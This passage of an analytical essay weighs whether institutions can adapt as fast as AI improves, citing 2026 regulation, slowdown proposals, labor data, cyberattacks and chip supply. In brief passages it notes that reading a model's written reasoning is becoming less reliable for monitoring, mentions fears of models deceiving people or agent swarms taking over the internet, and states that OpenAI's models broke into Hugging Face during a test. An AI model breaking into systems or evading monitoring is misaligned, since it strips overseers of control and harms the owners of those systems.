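They think AI is likely to cause acceleration on this scale, though unevenly. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, while drug development and particle physics would still be limited by slow or expensive experiments. Code-based threats would therefore tend to arrive before threats that require laboratory work.

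The thought experiment shows what would happen if institutions kept their usual pace, but not that they would keep it. As evidence that they would, MacAskill and Moorhouse point to the Covid vaccines. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) committee met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, while thousands of people were dying of the disease. The delay was possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. In less urgent cases the delays are far longer. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process.

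### Laws, patches and new models

AI companies work to a much shorter schedule. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*.

The EU has postponed the special duties that its AI Act places on high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but an amendment moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Congress has not passed it. Most of its measures would start 18 months after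 it became law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The table sets these periods against METR's time horizon. The last column assumes that the horizon goes on doubling every 3.6 months.

| Period | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 2–3 months | 1.5- to 1.8-fold |
| Open models' lag in cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 3- to 4-fold |
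| December 2026 to the first EU high-risk duties | 12 months | 10-fold |
| Passage of the SAFE AI Act to the start of most measures | 18 months | 32-fold |
| December 2026 to the later EU high-risk duties | 20 months | 47-fold |

A 32-fold increase would take the horizon from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. A legislator writing the SAFE AI Act today would have to anticipate models with that horizon. But the trend may not last, and it applies to tasks whose results a computer can check. The EU's high-risk duties also don't target the most dangerous abilities, so their postponement is better evidence of the speed of lawmaking than of how well Europe is protected.

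Software repair can be much faster. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). On October 26, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but no mass exploitation.

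Five days is early to judge, and the defenders had the advantage of finding the flaws first. Websites are also fairly easy to update, whereas the operator of a power station may be unable to install a fix without shutting equipment down, and some old machines get no fixes at all. But the PHP case shows that people can organize a defense of a large part of the internet within days.

The main weakness of the third premise is that the smoking example shows how long societies took to adapt, which may be far longer than they needed. Many governments knew what to do about tobacco but lacked the will to do it. The EU chose to postpone its high-risk duties, and the amendment that did so also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. That ban applied from December 2, 2026, a little over four months after the amendment took effect, as the European Commission announced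 in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

Responses still take a minimum amount of time, from days for a software fix to several years for a new treaty or regulator. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that only the slower responses can deal with. A lack of will also causes delay. If governments act quickly only once damage is visible, they will be too late to prevent a harm whose first instance is a disaster.

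### What people can do beforehand

Amodei supports the fourth premise from experience. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic believed that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. Amodei feared that a detailed law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, including California's SB 53 in 2025.

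Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules. He wants independent testers to check the most powerful models for four dangers, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he wants the government to be able to block a model that fails. He also worries that policymakers' early steps are at least a year behind the technology, so by his own account, waiting for better evidence had a downside.

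But much useful preparation does not require knowing exactly what is coming. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals, which helps whether the grid fails because of an AI, a human hacker or a storm. Governments and companies can also adopt rules that take effect only if a test shows that a model has a specific dangerous ability. Until then, such a rule requires little more than running the test.

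The fourth premise is still true as written, since nobody can prepare for everything. It is harder to say how much of the remaining work can wait until AI is good enough to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a skeptic who thinks nearly all of it can, and that only alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend, has to come first. The skeptic argues that superintelligent AI will take over if it is not aligned, making other preparations useless, and that aligned AI can solve the other problems better than people could.

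*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that some work can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, spending more today on searching for new drugs by hand has limited value. Nanotechnology and techniques for changing people's preferences will probably come late, so most preparation for them can wait, although a few people should learn about them now.

But some problems will come before the AI that could solve them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. That group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, and would be unlikely to ask it how to restore democracy. AI might also become good at propaganda before it could help protect public debate.

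Other opportunities will disappear. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and may make important agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last major space treaty has barely changed in nearly sixty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that the United States and China could agree now that whoever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything, but a country that had already won would have no reason to make that bargain.

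Adapting would also take time because treaties take years to negotiate, officeholders serve fixed terms, and the people in charge may need years to learn enough to use AI's advice well. An AI can draft a treaty in seconds, but that does not make two governments trust each other any sooner.

I find this reply convincing for political problems.

 It is weaker for technical ones such as insecure software, where a better AI could supply a solution that people can install at once.

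### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

Most of the prominent people who called for a slowdown in 2026 work at the companies that would have to slow down. Anthropic raised the idea in early June, and in late July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. Around the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help pace the automation of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*.

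In his September 6 essay, Pachocki argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and its tests indicated that this was becoming less reliable. Pachocki hoped for voluntary slowdowns that would last until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday, as Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

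Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). He warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. Under his plan, as described in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. The US government would relax antitrust law so that companies could agree on safety standards. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies did not speed up while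 American ones slowed down.

Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment, though he was not asking for a halt. In the inequality above, that is a *D* of one to two years. Two years would cover the 18-month wait built into the SAFE AI Act, but one year would not, and both are much shorter than the seven or eight years a drug approval takes. Amodei and Pachocki mainly wanted time for safety researchers. Courts, schools and regulators may not be able to change much in a year, even if that is long enough to improve alignment.

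Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei. Musk had also signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but Amodei and Altman had not signed it. Amodei explained that the models of 2023 were not powerful enough to act coherently in the world or to deceive people to any significant extent, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

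### Why others opposed it

President Trump rejected the idea within two days, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He argued that the United States could not give up its lead over China and that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, criticized the idea of Congress acting (Reporter.gr, *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών της τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, sided with Trump.

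Others doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that companies that feared superintelligence could simply agree not to build it, and should not demand their preferred regulations in return. The investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving because it would hold back competitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits negotiated by the leading AI companies. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026).

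A warning can be true even if it is self-interested. Dorsey's point is more useful because it concerns who should set the limits. Sacks was also partly right that companies can act alone. OpenAI had paused training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September. Toner saw the pause as a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In her view, pacing means companies taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman agreed companies could begin without new legislation or an antitrust exemption.

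But two weeks is only about a seventh of METR's doubling time, and longer pauses hurt a company more. The analyst Gene Munster compared the industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever its rivals do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. He expected the slowdown to be like driving at 195 miles an hour instead of 200. Investors were also funding new competitors. Recursive Superintelligence, a startup pursuing self-improving AI, had raised $650 million, according to The Straits Times.

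Enforcement could change those incentives, but it would be difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, so one way to enforce a slowdown would be to limit the computing that companies may use for research.

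MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a large lead could slow down during the most dangerous period, especially if it promised to share the benefits with those behind it. They also mention an option that conflicts with Amodei's plan. Developers could make more of the possible software improvements now, which would leave fewer for AI to make in a rush later. Progress could then be slower at its peak. Whether that is wise depends on how well people would use the earlier years, and Amodei thinks safety work is already behind.

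This part of the fifth premise has held up fairly well so far. In November, two months after the calls for a slowdown, METR found a doubling time of 3.6 months, and OpenAI had released another model by then. Two months is too short to show that a slowdown is impossible, but the proposal needs governments to cooperate, and the US president had rejected it.

### Using AI to respond faster

The alternative is to speed up the response. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. He thinks defenders have only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical systems. If the companies with the best models let defenders use them first, defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have models as good. The PHP audits are a small example of this.

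George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said that slowing the best models would not remove the danger from those already in circulation. A slowdown could even shorten Toner's adaptation buffer, because defenders would have less of a head start if the leading companies slowed down and the developers of open models did not. The effect would be smaller if open models advance mainly by copying the leading ones, because their progress would then slow too.

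Toner thinks using the best AI against weaker AI will partly work in some cases. Someone still has to install the fixes, pay for them and train the staff. She doubts adaptation would be enough if several new threats came within a few years, together with economic disruption and an international crisis.

AI could also help people make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect it to produce better forecasts, check arguments and help rival governments find agreements they would otherwise miss. But officials may be unable or unwilling to use it. When they wrote in 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful public models. Leaders often choose advisers for loyalty, and might also prefer an AI that agreed with them.

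The steps that AI cannot speed up limit how much time it can save. Suppose that, of the three years needed to secure the water utilities, one is spent passing a law and agreeing on a budget, and two on technical work. If AI makes the technical work ten times as fast, the whole job takes 1.2 years. Even if the technical work took no time, the job would still take a year, which is longer than the six to seven months by which open models trail in cybersecurity.

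Governments can shorten the political part by making some of the decisions in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing now on a trigger that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each advance might look too small to justify emergency action. A legislature could debate and approve powers and money beforehand, to take effect when the trigger is reached. It would also need a way to find out when that happened, and AI companies would hold most of the evidence.

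## Whether society changes as fast as AI improves

A model that can do a job doesn't change how people work until a company builds it into a usable product, people learn to use the product, and organizations rearrange their work around it. If those steps take decades, AI's impact on society could grow slowly even while its capabilities grow fast. People would then have longer to adapt to any harm from widespread use.

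Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to take decades to transform most fields. By "normal" they mean that AI will probably spread the way earlier general-purpose technologies did, not that its effects will be small or predictable. In their newsletter of the same name, they add that their forecast does not depend on AI hitting a limit, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. A breakthrough like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore does not refute their forecast.

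### From a model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path into invention, innovation (turning the invention into products), adoption by early users, and adaptation, which mainly means reorganizing work and the rules around it. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The path runs from language models to AI code editors, then to individuals who make simple apps with them, and eventually to software tailored to each person.

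A car insurer would go through the same stages. The invention is a model that estimates the repair bill from a photograph of a dented door. To turn this into a product, a software company has to connect the model to the insurer's policies and payment system, and make sure its estimates are rarely badly wrong. The insurer's claims adjusters then learn when to trust the estimate and when to send someone to look at the car. Finally, the insurer lets the software pay small claims without an adjuster, and decides who is responsible for a mistaken payment.

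Products lag behind models partly because benchmarks are easier than jobs. *Lab vs. Life*, from Second Thoughts, argues that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work. According to Prospect, hospitals' attempts to predict conditions such as sepsis with AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor have studied, often failed on real patients. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, declared nine years before the magazine's article that people should stop training radiologists, but hospitals still employ them.

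Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. Reorganization usually takes longest because many people have to agree to it, including some who will be worse off. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

Most of the benefit may also come only at this last stage. Suppose the insurer takes ten days to settle a claim. An adjuster works on it for two hours, and the customer spends the rest of the time waiting for an inspection and a manager's signature. If AI does the adjuster's work in a few seconds, the customer still waits almost ten days. The wait gets much shorter only when the insurer accepts photographs instead of an inspection and drops the signature. Narayanan and Kapoor say they repeatedly see AI take on work that earlier software had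 already sped up, while the real bottlenecks persist because of regulation or other outside constraints.

### The electric motor

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David wanted to explain why computers were spreading through American business without showing up in the productivity statistics. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

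In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Factory owners who bought electric motors early on often replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts. Narayanan says in a conversation published by O'Reilly that this brought little advantage. The advantage came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

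Replacing drive shafts with an electric motor on each machine usually meant building a new factory, and an owner with a working steam plant had good reason to run it until it wore out. Growing industries, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, electrified sooner because they were building new plants anyway. An office that uses AI to write the same memos faster, for the same chain of approvals, is roughly like an early factory that switched to electric power but kept the shafts.

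For much of the forty years, motors were still improving and electricity was still getting cheaper, so factory owners were partly waiting for a better product. The same delay therefore can't be assumed for AI. David's history is better evidence about the order of events than about their speed. Factory owners replaced the power source first and got most of the gain later, from redesigning the factory.

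### Why AI could spread faster

Most offices need no new wiring to use AI because they already have computers and internet connections. Their staff can try a new model on the day a developer releases it, although the developer still needs enough data centers to serve them all. Much of the delay in David's account came from owners who did not want to scrap their buildings and machinery. A company that wants to use AI in its accounts department does not have to wait for buildings or machinery to wear out.

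Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet often had to wait until they could afford a computer, and meanwhile they got some practice at work or at a friend's house. With AI, that wait is gone. They think this has sped up diffusion only slightly, because people don't necessarily use a capability once they have access to it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. Among American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

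Their most striking example is that less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users were using its reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after the first of them came out. But this example also shows that a better product can remove a barrier quickly. With GPT-5, OpenAI began choosing the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically without users having to retrain or reorganize anything.

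One reader of AI as Normal Technology replied that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost any other company's. Revenue is a better measure than the number of users, because customers who keep paying presumably benefit from the products, but it does not show whether they have changed how they work.

The most serious challenge to the comparison with electricity is that AI might do the work of installing itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI will come to resemble a remote employee, whom a company can take on without first building special software. He thought this might happen before companies had finished installing weaker systems, in which case the economic effect would be sudden. Slow early adoption would then make the later change more abrupt.

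Hiring is a reasonable comparison, since a company that takes on a good accountant does not redesign its offices. But employers also decide which records a newcomer may open and which payments they may approve, and they usually widen those permissions over months. Employers may be more careful with AI, because a thousand copies of one model could all make the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor answer arguments of this kind by saying that many of the limits on AI lie outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

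According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan told an interviewer that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That has partly happened. OpenAI's agents now complete many research tasks unaided, but they do so inside OpenAI. In 2025 the company was still sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to get its models working there.

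*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's impact may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. That seems right to me, because AI adoption that was slow for five years and then jumped would look much the same in its third year as electrification, which was slow for forty years.

### Adoption and profits

The best early evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. The economists compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT came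 out for workers who used chatbots and those who did not, and for workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not.

Chatbots were already widespread and most employers encouraged their use, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation they studied. They could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time, roughly an hour in a full-time week. This supports the view that use can spread long before work changes. However, the evidence is now mostly historical, because the data end before companies had agents that could finish tasks that take several hours.

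More recent figures show that AI use is widespread but often infrequent. A quarter of US businesses, and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms, use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. The two surveys are compatible because the Census figure counts a small bakery and a large bank as one business each, while Gallup's 53 percent includes anyone who uses AI at work even a few times a year.

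McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that this share was flat. But METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, grows at least threefold a year. If profits depended mainly on what the best model can do, the share of companies reporting an effect should have risen.

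Some real changes don't show up in profits, though. If every law firm uses AI to write longer and better briefs, none of them gains an advantage, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this arms race is common in legal services. Companies may also pass their savings on to customers. But neither explanation makes it likely that most companies have already reorganized themselves around AI.

### The missing white-collar jobs

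Employment might be changing faster than profits. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adjust to AI, published a report on white-collar jobs in the United States. There are about 31.9 million of these jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5 percent) fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

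The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the gap. Interest rates rose, and companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. The timing supports that caution. April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any company could have reorganized its work around AI. The Danish study found no effect on hours for well over a year after that.

The report's figures on job advertisements are more suggestive. In industries that use AI widely, the share of entry-level postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. In the broader economy, that share had barely changed. But the industries that use AI widely, such as software, may also have hired the most during the pandemic boom, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of AI either.

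Other evidence on AI and early-career jobs is mixed. The consultancy PwC counted about 11 million early-career job postings worldwide in 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018, according to Fortune (2026). SAN's *Can Big Tech’s biggest AI disruptors ease the disruption* cites researchers who think employers' reluctance to let inexperienced staff work remotely has raised unemployment among recent graduates more than AI has. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* finds no broad evidence of mass displacement, but cites Anthropic research that points to slower hiring of young people in some jobs exposed to AI.

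I think AI probably explains part of the recent weakness in entry-level hiring, but nobody can yet tell how much. Hiring could plausibly react first, because a manager who expects AI to do more of the work next year can leave a vacancy open without redesigning anything. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who runs RAISE US, expects larger disruption only after companies have restructured, and told Chalfant in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* that "we have a bit of time". But her group's report suggests that young people may feel the effects of AI before their employers have finished installing it.

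### Cyberattacks

The argument that AI will spread slowly through society is much weaker for harms that do not depend on institutions adopting it. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that organizations in several sectors had lost services or suffered break-ins.

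The attackers used programs that security staff normally use to test their own systems. The software searches the internet for systems it can reach, tries lists of weak passwords, and abuses the interfaces that other programs use to fetch data. Weaknesses that had gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Some of these tools, such as Artex and Cairn, appeared only this year and are free to download. Attackers run them on cheap open models or on better ones through illegally resold access.

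So attackers also had to wait for a product and then learn to use it. But they could skip the reorganization, because a criminal does not need a regulator's approval or a colleague's cooperation. A criminal can also use a tool that is far too unreliable for a hospital. If software works once in a thousand attempts, a criminal who tries it on 100,000 companies gets into a hundred of them.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about eight times as many per day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count does not show how many. The number of separate attacks may also have risen less than the number of reports, because one break-in at a company that stores data for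 others can lead to many reports.

The British evidence is even harder to quantify. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC gave support in 337 incidents, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that it handled 429 the year before, nearly half of them nationally significant. If the two counts use the same definitions, serious incidents fell by more than half just before the autumn rise, so anyone judging the danger from the annual figures would have been reassured.

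Slow adoption matters here, but it hurts the defenders. The NCSC says that the attacks exploit no new kinds of flaw, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Richard Horne, its chief executive, blames organizations that have "got away with tech on the cheap", according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. Changing default passwords and replacing old equipment are the kind of changes that take institutions years. The British government has promised £60 million for the first phase of a national Cyber Shield and £70 million for a center that looks for vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, but someone still has to fix the vulnerabilities the center finds.

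Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this supports their policy, since they want governments to build resilience and better basic security is a form of resilience. They also argued that automated searches for flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers, and the PHP audits in October are an example. But they think people can worry less about how fast capabilities improve because capabilities take a long time to have an impact, and with cyberattacks the impact came quickly. They also wrote that risks arise when AI is deployed rather than developed, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

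### Mathematics

Mathematics is an old profession with slow institutions. In late July 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI spoke with more than 20 mathematicians at their field's largest congress, in Philadelphia. The resulting article, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, reports that many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future, and that a fair number had found it helpful in limited ways. By contrast, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at mathematicians' current work very shortly, and was leaving to work on safety at OpenAI.

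In August, OpenAI announced AI solutions to ten major open problems, and in September it announced one to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. From September 17 to October 8, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed graduate students and postdocs about AI, using an online form that colleagues passed on to other departments. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports that 69.9 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. About 9 percent said it had risen (The Algorithmic Bridge, *New Survey*), and about 76 percent felt less motivated to do research because of AI (VietNamNet, *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề*).

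The three students warn that this was not rigorous data collection. People who were worried may have been more likely to answer, and about 85 percent of respondents were graduate students, who have no secure job to fall back on. The reporter in Philadelphia had also interviewed prominent professors, so the difference between July and October is partly due to who was speaking. But a survey today might well find more pessimism, because almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems on October 6 and before the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November.

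These answers are about expectations, and people who doubt their future in a field may still stay. But young mathematicians had also changed how they work, mostly without help from their universities. About 85 percent of respondents named tasks they use AI for. Of the 181 who said how they paid for a subscription, 62 percent paid at least part of the cost themselves, and 23 percent had access through their department or university.

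More importantly, AI companies could change mathematics without mathematicians adopting anything, whereas an insurer's claims process changes only if the insurer changes it. A proof settles a problem no matter who finds it, and a computer can often check it, so OpenAI could do part of the profession's work from outside and publish the result. One respondent described a laboratory that had decided to use little AI on a project. A visitor heard about the unfinished work and then sent the laboratory's head an AI-generated proof of one of the problems.

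Mathematics still depends on slow work that Brandenberger and colleagues asked about and call "proof digestion", which means explaining a proof until other mathematicians understand it deeply. Nobody can do that for hundreds of papers in a few weeks. Universities had also not settled how to judge a candidate whose papers rely on AI. One respondent feared that if the criteria stayed the same, hiring would become a struggle between people who could afford the best models and people who could not. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a total of $15 million to a fund for mathematicians, but that does not settle how universities should judge candidates.

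### Which changes are slow

Institutions change slowly when the people inside them have to agree to the change, especially when mistakes are expensive and hard to detect. Hospitals, insurers and government offices are likely to take years to reorganize around AI, even if the models are already good enough. The profit figures and the Danish data fit this. There is little evidence so far that a general AI would transform every workplace within months of its invention.

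Change is fast when one person or company can act and get results without anyone else's agreement. Examples include cyberattacks, solving an open problem in mathematics, and deciding not to hire. Much of the economy lies between these cases and those where others must agree. An insurer that refuses to reorganize may be safe for years because a competitor needs a license and money to pay claims, but a translation agency could lose its customers to a new company that needs neither. Newcomers can start with the new arrangement instead of converting an old one, as in David's growing industries.

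The kind of change also affects what evidence people should wait for before acting. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments adjust workforce policy in response to observed effects on the labor market, but base safety and security measures on what AI can do. Acting on capabilities is sensible for cyberattacks, since waiting for observed effects in Britain would have meant doing nothing until organizations were already losing services. Waiting for observed effects is harder to accept for young workers, because more than three years after white-collar employment began to fall, economists still cannot say how much of the decline AI has caused.

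## Limits set by chips, memory and money

A criminal or a mathematician can use AI without waiting for an institution to change, but they still depend on a trained model and the chips to run it.

### What makes up a training run

The compute of a training run is the product of four factors:

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time.

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilization is the share of that speed a training program uses. Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, using about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to a 2024 study by Epoch AI. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so at full speed the chips would have done almost 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time. Utilization was therefore about 40 percent.

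*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Longer training runs contributed little, since their length grew by only about 20 percent a year. Epoch AI doubts that runs will ever exceed a year, because developers want to adopt better methods sooner. Chip utilization also cannot exceed 100 percent, so most of the growth had to come from more and faster chips. If compute grows fourfold a year and run length accounts for a factor of 1.2, the remaining growth is 3.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity at a single data center has grown at about that rate since August 2024, doubling every seven months (Epoch AI).

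Total computing power depends on both the number of chips and their speed. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The total computing power of those shipments doubled because the average chip was also about a fifth faster. A chip also runs faster when it works with less precise numbers. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

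### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip needs three scarce inputs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the calculations. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores the model's numbers next to the logic dies and delivers them quickly. TSMC then joins the dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

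AI was able to grow quickly at first because it took over capacity that already existed. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and their factories could easily switch to new designs. That reserve has since run out for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but not for advanced logic. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. They can get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, but they have to wait for new production lines to get more packaging or memory.

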